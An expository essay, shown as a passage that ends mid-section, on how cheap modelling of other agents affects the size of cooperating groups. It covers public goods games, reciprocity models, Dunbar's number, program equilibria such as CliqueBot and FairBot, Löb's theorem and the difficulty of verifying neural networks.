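# Cheap modelling of other agents and the size of cooperating groups

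## Why large groups find cooperation hard, and what cheap modelling might change

In game theory, modelling another agent means predicting what it will do. People do this from knowing someone for a long time or from what they hear about them. Computer programs can do it more directly, by reading another program's code, simulating it, or recognising it as a copy of themselves. An agent can then act on its prediction, for instance by cooperating only with agents it expects to cooperate too.

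Biologists and economists have long found cooperation between two unrelated individuals fairly easy to explain, and cooperation among hundreds much harder. Part of the difficulty may be that each new member adds to the work of predicting what everyone else will do. If modelling others took less work, as it may for programs that can inspect one another, larger groups might be able to cooperate. Whether they would depends first on what tempts members not to cooperate.

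### Two players, then many

Two farmers share an irrigation ditch, and each decides whether to spend a day clearing it. A farmer who clears it gives up a day worth 1 and raises the harvest on each farm by 0.75, or 1.5 in total. The table shows each farmer's net gain, with farmer A's first.

| | B digs | B stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| A digs | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| A stays at home | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

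Whatever B does, A gets 0.25 more by staying at home than by digging. The same is true for B, so neither digs and both get 0, although each would get 0.5 if both dug. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are better off if all cooperate. Both staying at home is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

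The public goods game extends the dilemma to n players. Each may contribute 1. The contributions grow by a factor r, which is more than 1 and less than n, and every player receives an equal share of the result, including those who put nothing in. If k players contribute, then

payoff of a contributor = rk/n − 1

payoff of a non-contributor = rk/n

The farmers' game is the case with n = 2 and r = 1.5. A contributor gets back only r/n of its own contribution, so it loses 1 − r/n by contributing. With r at 1.5, that loss is 0.25 in a pair, 0.85 in a group of ten and 0.985 in a group of a hundred. If everyone cooperates, each player gains r − 1, or 0.5, whatever the group's size. Members of larger groups therefore gain the same amount from full cooperation but are more tempted to free-ride, the economists' term for benefiting from others' cooperation without cooperating.

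This arithmetic assumes that r stays fixed as the group grows, which isn't true of some goods. A lighthouse serves the hundredth ship as well as the first, so r rises in proportion to n and the personal loss from contributing stays the same. Experimenters have found that contributions fall with group size in some designs and rise in others, so larger groups tend to cooperate less, but there are known exceptions. The theory of reciprocity mostly covers the case where r is fixed.

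### Playing again and again

Farmers who share a ditch meet every season. Suppose that after each season another follows with probability w, and that A digs in the first season and afterwards only if B dug the season before. If B never digs, B gets 0.75 in the first season and nothing later. If B always digs, B gets 0.5 a season, for an expected total of 0.5/(1 − w). B therefore does better by digging if w is above one third. The prospect of future cooperation is then enough to keep B digging without enforcement.

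According to the folk theorem, a general result of this kind, players who care enough about the future can sustain in equilibrium nearly every outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when all the others act to hold it down. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general version of the theorem in 1986, with an extra technical condition for three or more players. In the public goods game, the worst the others can do is contribute nothing. The best reply is to contribute nothing either, so the minimax payoff is 0. Full contribution gives everyone 0.5 in a group of any size, so it is one of the outcomes the theorem covers.

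The theorem therefore sets no limit on the size of cooperating groups. It also allows many other equilibria, including ones in which nobody ever contributes and ones in which members hold one another to something useless or harmful. Schonmann and Boyd, in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, make this point about human societies, where systems of reward and punishment can stabilise a wide range of behaviours, including some that harm everyone involved. In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that each player sees what the others did and already follows the right strategy. It does not explain how a population of non-cooperators would reach that state.

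### Boyd and Richerson's model

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson took up that problem in 1988 with a model of reciprocity in "sizable groups". Their players inherit or copy a strategy rather than reasoning about the future, and strategies that earn more become more common. The population sorts into groups of n, and each group plays the public goods game repeatedly. After each round, the game continues with probability w.

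Two kinds of player compete. Unconditional defectors never contribute. Reciprocators contribute in the first round, and after that only if at least a certain number, a, of the other n − 1 members contributed in the previous round. In the strictest version, a equals n − 1, so a single defection ends cooperation for good.

Take first a population made up entirely of strict reciprocators, and drop one defector into it. The defector collects r(n − 1)/n in the first round and nothing after that. Players in undisturbed groups collect r − 1 in every round. The reciprocators do better, and the defector's strategy dies out, if

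w > (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

This condition is surprisingly mild. As n grows, the right-hand side rises towards 1/r but never exceeds it. With r at 1.5, a two-thirds chance of another round is enough for a group of any size. So once everybody is a strict reciprocator, size alone does not allow defectors to invade.

Getting started is another matter. A lone reciprocator among defectors contributes once, loses 1 − r/n, and gives up. If groups form at random, rare reciprocators hardly ever find themselves together, so the strategy cannot spread. Boyd and Richerson therefore also considered groups in which like tends to meet like, as happens when relatives live near each other. Let s be the chance that any given groupmate of a rare reciprocator is a reciprocator too. The whole group then consists of reciprocators with probability s to the power n − 1, and under the strict rule only such groups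 keep cooperating beyond the first round. The strategy spreads when

sⁿ⁻¹ × (r − 1) × w/(1 − w) > 1 − (r/n)(1 + (n − 1)s).

The left side is the gain from later rounds, of which there are w/(1 − w) on average, and the right side is the average loss in the first round. The exponent makes the condition hard to meet in large groups. The next table gives the conditions for r = 1.5 and s = 0.25, the relatedness of half-siblings.

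| Group size n | Personal loss from contributing | Smallest w that keeps defectors out once reciprocators are common | Further rounds needed for rare reciprocators to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 44 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.62 | about 15,900 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.64 | about 1.2 billion |

The third column barely changes between four players and sixteen, but the last column increases enormously. Half-siblings in pairs need hardly any repetition for reciprocity to become established, but in groups of sixteen they would have to play for longer than any animal lives.

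A more forgiving rule makes it easier for cooperation to start. If reciprocators in groups of eight keep contributing as long as five of the other seven do, the number of further rounds they need falls from about 15,900 to about 260. But once forgiving reciprocators are common, the other seven members of a group keep contributing despite a single free-rider, who collects 1.31 a round, compared with 0.5 for each member of a group with no free-riders. Free-riders therefore multiply, and at best the population settles on a mixture of the two types. Strict rules protect cooperation once it is common, but they can hardly get it started. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

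Later models have softened this conclusion without overturning it. Takezawa and Price's *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (2010) lets players contribute any amount, instead of all or nothing, and adjust it to what the others gave. A much wider range of starting populations then ends up cooperating. Yet reciprocators can realistically invade a population of pure defectors only if cooperation is close to its maximum efficiency, so Takezawa and Price expect the change to matter for large groups only under unusual circumstances. Schonmann and Boyd derive a formula for how much relatedness conditional cooperators need to spread. Modest relatedness is enough if they require only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, but they need high relatedness if they require nearly everyone to. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*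 adds a two-level population, with groups inside larger groups as among foragers. It reports that earlier work underestimated the range of conditions in which cooperation can begin, because that work assumed an unrealistic pattern of who ends up grouped with whom. The table's last column assumes a simple pattern of that sort, so its direction is more reliable than its exact numbers.

Reciprocity has a further weakness in groups larger than two, because withdrawing in protest also hurts members who did nothing wrong. When A stops digging because B stopped, A hurts only B. In a group of ten with r = 1.5, a member who withdraws takes 0.15 from each of the nine others. Eight of them are innocent, and together they lose 1.2. In the next round, each of them counts one fewer contributor, and if they follow a strict rule they stop too. Anyone who sees only contributions cannot tell a reciprocator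 who is punishing from a free-rider. Accidents set off the same collapse, and they are more likely in larger groups. If each willing member has a 1% chance of failing to contribute in a given round, a pair gets through the round without a lapse 98% of the time, and a group of a hundred does so 37% of the time.

Fining only the culprit would spare the innocent, but somebody has to impose the fine, which usually leaves them worse off. People seem willing to do it anyway. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, start from laboratory and field evidence that people punish non-cooperators even when they will never meet them again. They call this a puzzle because, in models at the time, altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups. Reputation and formal institutions can also target sanctions at the culprit, and they too depend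 on somebody knowing who did what.

### What it costs to know the others

Such knowledge takes effort, and the best-known attempt to measure the resulting limit comes from the study of monkeys and apes. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the group sizes of primates with the size of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which many researchers think handles social life. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, he found that group size correlated with relative neocortex size but not with ecological variables. He proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can monitor at once.

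A year later Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the line to people. His data covered 36 genera of primates, and the best fit was

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C,

where N is the mean group size and C is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. For humans C is 4.1, about half as large again as in any other primate, and the equation gives a group of 147.8. Dunbar put the 95% confidence limits at 100 and 231 and warned that extrapolating so far beyond the data was a risky procedure, which he defended as exploratory. Other measures of brain size gave predictions between 108 and 249.

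Dunbar then looked for human groups of about that size. Ethnographers' censuses of hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators showed three layers of grouping: overnight camps of 30 to 50 people, intermediate groups of 100 to 200, often clans or villages, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The middle layer averaged 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. Dunbar also cited the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that farms in common and splits a settlement when it reaches about 150 people. The match is suggestive, but having three layers to choose from weakens it. Dunbar's reason for choosing the middle layer was that its members know each other personally.

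Much of Dunbar's 1993 paper is about how social knowledge became easier to acquire, which is more relevant here than his famous number. Monkeys and apes maintain alliances by grooming, which would take up too much of the day in a group of 150. Dunbar suggested that language evolved as a more efficient substitute that lets people learn how others behave faster than they could by watching them. People in his sample spent about 60% of their conversation time on relationships and personal experiences. On this account, gossip lets people predict how others will behave without having observed them, and our ancestors' groups grew when it became available. The hypothesis is hard to test, but it resembles the claim about programs that read each other's code, in that both link larger groups to easier prediction of others.

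Later counts of personal networks have tended to be close to the predicted figure. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) compiles estimates from Christmas card lists, phone records, wedding guest lists, e-mail and Facebook, which range from 78 to 250 with a mean of about 154. Dunbar's *Social cognition on the Internet* (2012) attributes the limit partly to cognition and partly to time, since friendships decay unless people spend time on them. Predicting a friend's behaviour faster would not by itself provide that time.

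The statistical evidence for Dunbar's number is much weaker than its fame suggests. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the analysis with larger datasets and with methods that account for shared ancestry, which makes closely related species resemble one another and so not count as independent evidence. Their Bayesian estimates of human group size ranged from 69 to 109, and their generalized least squares estimates from 16 to 42. The 95% intervals were very wide, spanning 4 to 520 across the Bayesian analyses and 2 to 336 across the others. The analysis they consider the best test gives 69, with an interval from 3.8 to 292. They also point out that a regression on mean group sizes predicts an average, while people who quote 150 generally mean a maximum. Dunbar had considered this and argued for using the mean, because primate groups at their largest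 are about to break up.

Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that nobody can derive a cognitive limit on human groups in this way. They are convincing about the number itself, since an interval from 4 to 292 rules out very little, but the width of that interval does not show that keeping track of others takes no effort. Other critics question the reasoning behind the number. Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number*, doubt that a causal link between neocortex and group size carries over to people, whose customs and social structures can make up for what brains lack. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (2025) describes the link between group size and cognitive ability as highly debated even for animals, because the size of a group is a poor measure of how complicated its relationships are.

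*Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* (2014) relays a comparison between the Amazonian villages of the Yanomama, which split when they pass about 200 people, and those of the Kayapó, which reach 600 to 800. The Kayapó divide their villages into nested segments, so no one has to process information about everybody. If that explanation is right, group size is limited by how much each member must know, and a group can raise the limit by reorganising, without anyone becoming cleverer.

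### Coordination and cooperation

Computer models let us examine the effort of getting information more directly, but most of them concern coordination rather than cooperation. In a coordination problem, the agents only need to match. Drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, and once the others keep left, nobody wants to keep right. In a cooperation problem, such as the ditch, each agent is tempted not to do its part when the others do theirs.

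David-Barrett (2023), in *Human group size puzzle*, studies how a group coordinates, assuming that its members cooperate. Each agent starts with a random compass heading, and the group must end up facing roughly the same way. Agents meet in pairs, only with their own acquaintances, and at each meeting both turn to the midpoint between their headings. Keeping acquaintances takes effort, so agents have fewer when it takes more. Larger groups' headings are more scattered when the limited time runs out. If the task fails above a certain level of scatter, groups can only work up to a certain size.

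When the task allows an average disagreement of 10 degrees, agents with three acquaintances and 35 meetings each can form groups of at most 13. Giving each agent a fourth acquaintance nearly doubles the maximum, to 23, even with only 30 meetings each. With four acquaintances and 40 meetings each, the maximum is 44.

*Processing power limits social group size* (David-Barrett and Dunbar, 2013) presents an earlier model of what agents have to compute, in which the kinds of information they can acquire and process vary. Each additional kind let groups grow past a size at which they would otherwise have stopped. It also required more sophisticated processing, which was a handicap wherever the best group size was small. This suggests that agents should develop richer models of each other only when a large group is worth having.

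The most explicit formula comes from research on organisations. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* (2019) lets a team of N people produce μN^β and subtracts a communication cost of λN², because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team. Here μ measures productivity, β how output rises with numbers, and λ the cost of communication. Net output peaks at

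N* = (μβ/2λ)^(1/(2−β)).

If β is 1, so that individual outputs add up, halving the communication cost doubles the best team size. If people make each other more productive and β is 1.5, halving the cost quadruples it. Taken literally, the formula implies that large societies should split into independent teams of size N*. The paper acknowledges that this is obviously false of production. The remedy, given in its title, is hierarchy, which means most pairs don't need to talk.

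These models all support the view that groups can be larger when information is easier to get, but none of them includes free-riders. Some researchers think free-riders should be left out. *Language as a coordination tool evolves slowly* (2016) attributes much of the difficulty in explaining large human groups to the habit of treating cooperation as trade, and instead treats group living as coordinated action. This may well be right for animals that bunch together against predators, but it doesn't address the ditch example. A farmer who learns for certain that the other nine will dig has no more reason to dig than before, unless their digging depends on what they predict about him.

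### The claim, step by step

Modelling could address that dependence better than reciprocity does. A reciprocator can respond only after a defection, so in Boyd and Richerson's model a defector gains r(n − 1)/n in the first round, and a reciprocator among defectors wastes its first contribution. Now suppose that every player can predict the others correctly before anyone acts, and contributes only if it predicts that all the others will. Nobody then contributes in a group with a known free-rider, so the free-rider gets 0 instead of r(n − 1)/n, and a conditional cooperator among free-riders loses nothing. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium even in a game played only once. When the players are programs that read each other, game theorists call such an outcome a program equilibrium.

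The largest group that can benefit from cooperation depends on how much modelling reduces each player's payoff. If modelling each of the others lowers a player's payoff by m, full cooperation in a group of n leaves everyone with r − 1 − (n − 1)m. This is above zero only when n is smaller than 1 + (r − 1)/m. With r at 1.5 and m at 0.05, cooperation is worthwhile in groups of up to ten. If m falls to 0.005, the maximum rises to a hundred.

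Making prediction easier does less to help cooperation get started. At s = 0.25, a rare agent that insists on seven partners of its own kind finds them in about one group out of 16,000, and even a very small fee for looking can cancel what it gains in those groups. Even after such agents become common, they still face a coordination problem. If everyone contributes only when all the others will, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to expect the others not to contribute and for no one to do so.

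Set out as a chain, the claim has four steps, each with its own objections.

1. Agents can predict one another. The objection that models of other agents are incomplete or mistaken, sometimes because the other agent wants them to be, attacks this step.
2. They make their own cooperation depend on the prediction. This step faces the charge of circularity: if my choice waits for yours and yours for mine, the reasoning may never end, or may end with everybody at home.
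3. They pay less for each prediction. Against this, a group of n needs n(n − 1) predictions, and far more if every simulation contains simulations of the others, so a lower price per prediction may not mean a lower bill. A second objection to the same step is that each member would rather let somebody else pay for the checking.
4. They therefore sustain cooperation among more agents, which experimenters have begun to test with groups of language-model agents. One objection here is that agents who are free to choose may stay outside, or settle for a small club. Another accepts that the cooperating group may grow and disputes the benefit, since easily modelled agents are also easier to exploit, and a group whose members can trust one another can collude against everyone else.

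## Agents that base their choices on each other's code

Game theorists use the program game to study agents that read each other's code. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of all the other programs and outputs the player's action. In the ditch example, each farmer would write a program that reads the neighbour's program and outputs either "dig" or "stay at home". A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

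The payoffs are unchanged, but A can no longer treat B's action as fixed, because B's program reads A's program before choosing.

The idea grew out of Anatol Rapoport's argument in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play only once, because they will reason alike and reach the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". It remains controversial, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 avoided the dispute by letting programs read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that both found a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the construction in a 1998 book on bounded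 rationality. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved a general theorem about it.

### Cooperating only with copies

McAfee and Howard's program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The comparison requires the program's own text, which it can rebuild from a description stored inside it, a standard trick called quining.

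If both farmers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both dig, and each gets 0.5. If A submits any other program, it won't match B's CliqueBot, so B's program stays at home. A then gets 0 if its own program also stays at home, and −0.25 if it digs. Both are worse than 0.5, so A has no reason to switch.

The version for the public goods game contributes 1 if all the other n − 1 programs are identical to it, and nothing otherwise. The payoffs are then

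everyone submits CliqueBot: r − 1 each

one player submits a program that does not contribute: 0 for that player

one player submits a different program that contributes: r/n − 1 for that player

Since r is more than 1 and less than n, r − 1 is positive and r/n − 1 is negative, so a player who deviates alone loses at least r − 1. If r is 1.5, the minimum loss is 0.5, whether the group has two members or ten thousand. In the ordinary game the temptation to free-ride grows with the group, but here a player gains nothing by deviating alone at any group size. This holds even if the players never meet again.

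Members also can't gain by leaving as a bloc. If c members switch together, the rest contribute nothing. The bloc then averages at most rc/n − 1 per member, or 0 if that is negative, and both are below r − 1.

So any number of programs can cooperate if they match exactly. But if one of a hundred programs contains an extra space, all hundred stop contributing and everyone gets 0, including the 99 players whose programs match. Suppose half of all programmers indent their code with tabs and half with spaces, and their code is otherwise identical. Two programs then match half the time, but ten programs all match in only one group out of 512. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

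A designer could give the program a list of other texts to accept. Somebody would then have to work out in advance which programs would cooperate in return, and in a group of n programs, each list would have to cover all the others.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare their texts can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. In a game played once by any number of players, any feasible combination of payoffs can be reached in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Unlike the ordinary folk theorem, this result does not require repeated play.

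All players submit the same text, which specifies an action for each position in the group if all n texts match. If one player's text differs, it tells the others to take the actions that hold that player to its minimax payoff, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. The programs can identify whose text differs and punish that player specifically, which reciprocators who see only contributions cannot do. Targeting makes no difference in the public goods game, because the only available punishment is to stop contributing, which hurts everybody.

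The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Ten farmers with r at 1.5 could all submit a program under which farmers one to seven dig and the other three rest. The seven get 0.05 each and the three get 1.05 each. None of the seven can improve on this, because a digger who submits anything else gets 0. (With only six digging, each digger would lose 0.1 and would do better to leave.) Everyone submitting a program that never contributes is also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but not certain.

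One of the main assumptions is that agents can read each other's code completely and without effort, so the effort of modelling others never limits the size of the group.

The other assumption is that the program a player shows is the program that runs. A farmer who could show the neighbour CliqueBot and then run something else would be back in the original dilemma. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalise this for two players in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks identical to the other player but takes any action the first player chooses, and players do not randomise between programs, then the outcomes of the program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the farmers' case, the ditch stays blocked. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable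 exchange of code one of the most artificial features of the set-up. Human institutions approximate it with contracts and published bylaws, and Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010) interpreted such programs in those terms.

### Proof in place of identical text

To cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, a program has to work out what they will do. It could run them, but if they run it in turn, the chain of simulations may never end. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

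No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program cooperates, so whenever FairBot cooperates, the other program does too.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This outcome is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) gave a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

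The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument for the FairBots runs as follows.

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and suppose that P has a proof.
2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
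3. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, by exhibiting the proof. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate, so by the third step above, they do cooperate. So if L is provable, both programs cooperate. This is L itself, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, both programs cooperate.

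No such argument leads the FairBots to defect, because their code does nothing in response to a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also study the reverse design, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because the same reasoning gives them a proof that they will defect. Critch and colleagues draw the lesson that two human organisations which cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other may stop once they can see how the other works. Easier modelling can therefore end cooperation as well as start it, depending on what the agents do when they are unsure.

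A real program also has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that programs that search only proofs of up to k characters still cooperate with each other if k is large enough. FairBot with such a limit is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CupodBot limited to proofs of ten characters cannot prove that a program consisting of the single instruction "defect" will defect, so it cooperates and loses. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample. DupocBot makes the opposite mistake and defects when its limit is too short.

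Proof-based programs cooperate despite differences that would make CliqueBot defect. Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful because defecting would score higher. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

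### Checking the proofs, and proving that a search failed

People easily make mistakes when reasoning about programs that reason about each other. Critch and colleagues set an easy exercise about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". According to their answer, it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against every program. If the program had a proof that it will defect, "if I cooperate, the other program defects" would follow, because the first half would be false. The program would therefore defect if such a proof existed, and Löb's theorem implies that one does.

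To rule out mistakes of this kind, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The theory has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language-model agents wrote most of it in about two months. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the core program checks their proofs, but they do have to trust ten definitions, such as the definition of a proof's length. Earlier work in Lean had covered only programs with unlimited searches. The framework contains proofs of what the programs in the new theory would do, because their searches would take far too long to run.

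The framework settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with itself. One of the 69 is DupocBot against CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. They expected DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate but could not prove it. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, but this symmetry did not prove that they take opposite actions, because the swap did not extend to the proof system, where the two words might play different roles.

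Duclaux and colleagues removed the difficulty by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. It adds two symbols for the actions to the standard axioms for whole numbers. One symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, but the axioms don't specify which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. In either case, the programs take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. This result holds for every search limit, but only for proof systems with this symmetry.

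The table gives the outcomes for both programs when the search limit is large.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | only CupodBot cooperates |
| CupodBot | both cooperate | both defect | only CupodBot cooperates | both defect |

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, neither finds a proof about the other, and each falls back on its default.

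Defaults also explain the nine pairings that remain unsettled. In each, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove that another's search fails. A limited search covers finitely many texts, so anyone could in principle confirm that it fails by checking them all, but a written record of that check may be much longer than the limit.

To see why, suppose that whenever a program's search for a proof of at most k characters fails, some proof of at most k characters shows what the program then does. Now consider a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would have a false conclusion. So the search fails and the program defects. By our supposition, some proof of at most k characters shows that it defects. But the search would have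 found that proof, which contradicts its failure.

Some failed searches therefore take more work to certify than to carry out. Nobody knows how much more in general. Duclaux and colleagues trace the unsettled pairings to an open question in logic: how long a proof does a system need to show that it contains no contradiction of length n or less? In practice, cooperation by default is hard for others to verify, so a designer who wants other programs to recognise a cooperative program should make it cooperate because of something its search found.

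### Groups of more than two

Barasz and colleagues listed games with more than two players among their open problems, partly with bargaining in mind, as when three programs must agree on how to divide a prize. In the public goods game, full contribution is an obvious target, and the two-player argument carries over to it. Suppose each program contributes if and only if it can prove that all the others will, and let E be the statement that all n contribute. A proof of E would give every program the proof it needs, so if E is provable, E is true. By Löb's theorem, E is then provable, and everybody contributes. If one member is an unconditional free-rider, nobody can prove that it will contribute, so nobody else contributes and the free-rider gets 0.

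Critch later published a shorter route in a blog post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Each member there looks for a proof of something weaker than E, namely "if E is provable, then E is true". In a follow-up, Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains this condition as the group being trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it can verify that it will. Members contribute if they can prove that the group is trustworthy. The argument rests on a lemma by James Payor, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets out its six lines of logic. In words:

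1. If everyone contributes, the group is trustworthy, because an if-then statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So anyone who had a proof that everyone contributes could turn it into a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. The members contribute if they can prove that the group is trustworthy.
4. So if there is a proof that everyone contributes, everyone does contribute. That is what trustworthy means, so we have proved that the group is trustworthy.
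5. The members can find this proof too, and they all contribute.

This proof is about a third as long as one that starts by deriving Löb's theorem, and it needs no self-referring sentence. Critch stated the result for three agents, but it does not depend on that number.

Payor's post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives two further designs for groups. In the first, each member works out what would follow if all the others could tell that it cooperates, and the proof then deals with the members one at a time. In the second, the group agrees on a process or leader that everyone trusts, which triggers cooperation once it has verified that this will lead everyone to cooperate. This makes the logic much simpler, but Payor warns that the group can be manipulated if the central check is unreliable.

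So the n-player version exists in theory, for agents that can search through proofs of any length, which Payor concedes is unrealistic. For programs with a search limit, the n-player DupocBot looks like a direct application of Critch's theorem for proofs of limited length, since adding just a few lines to a proof of E turns it into a proof that all the others contribute. But the limit would have to increase with the size of the group, because a proof about n different programs has to mention all of them.

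The trustworthiness condition may not protect members from a free-rider when proofs have a length limit. Suppose that one member never contributes, and that the others look for a proof of "if E has a proof of at most k characters, then E is true". E is false and has no proof, so the if-then statement is true only because its "if" part is false. A member that proved that E has no proof of at most k characters would therefore contribute alongside the free-rider. This cannot happen with unlimited proofs, because the system would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that it cannot. It might happen with a limit of k characters, depending on how long it takes to prove that a search has failed, which is the open question from the two-player case. The discussion under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* includes a rough version for limited proofs but not the calculations,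 and the Lean framework covers only two players.

Even where the proofs exist, the programs have to find them. The simplest search goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If each extra member added just ten characters to the shortest proof, and the alphabet had 50 symbols, the search would take 50 to the power 10, or about 100 million billion, times longer for each member who joined. Critch and colleagues answer that the programs can search in a better way, and that they finish in a fraction of a second if they try the right proof first. They conjectured that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, but they left building them as an open problem. Their point seems right for a group whose designers know roughly what kind of program to expect, since somebody can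 then prepare the proof in advance, but it is less reassuring for a group of strangers.

Members of these groups can cooperate even if their programs are worded differently. But as with CliqueBot, a single member can still stop everyone from cooperating, in this case if the others cannot prove that it will cooperate. Designers can prevent this by writing programs that require only some of the others to cooperate.

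### Why large neural networks are out of reach

All the programs so far are a few lines long, and you can read their decision rule in the code. For the argument from Löb's theorem, you need to know only that FairBot cooperates if it finds a certain proof. The code that runs a large neural network is also short, but it contains no such rule and is much the same whether or not the network cooperates. Whether it cooperates depends on billions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights, and nobody wrote them to express a rule.

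It is possible in principle to prove things about a network's weights, since the network computes its output by ordinary arithmetic, but the number of cases makes this hard. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof about a range of inputs has to cover every combination that can occur in that range. Some methods rule out many combinations at once, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A promise to cooperate is far from a simple property, because stating it formally would require defining what counts as cooperating in every situation the network might face.

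Löb's argument also requires that the agent will cooperate once it has a proof that the others will. FairBot's code makes this plain. For a network, somebody would have to prove it from the weights, and tests on examples would not be enough. Critch and colleagues are more hopeful about reasoning systems in general. Their results require a language that can express facts about programs, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and a way to represent those derivations and the resources they require. They expect highly general reasoners to have all three. They may be right, but a network's ability to follow the argument does not prove to others that it will act on it. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and language models, and hope that research into how networks work internally will help to close it.

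One way around the problem is for a network to write a short program that makes the decision for it. The others can then prove things about that program, and the network has the same role as the farmer who submits a program. But the others must be sure that the network cannot override the program later, just as Tennenholtz assumes that the program they read is the program that runs.

The other option is to run the network and see what it does. A recorded run proves how the network behaves on one exact input, provided it always gives the same output for that input. Simulation is therefore the more practical way to model agents whose code reveals little to a reader, if the agents can avoid simulating one another forever.

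## Simulating many agents at once

If A's program runs B's to find out what B will do, and B's runs A's for the same reason, neither program ever reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stopped this infinite regress for two players by adding randomness. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at the other player. Otherwise it runs the other player's program and copies the result. This approach is called grounded simulation.

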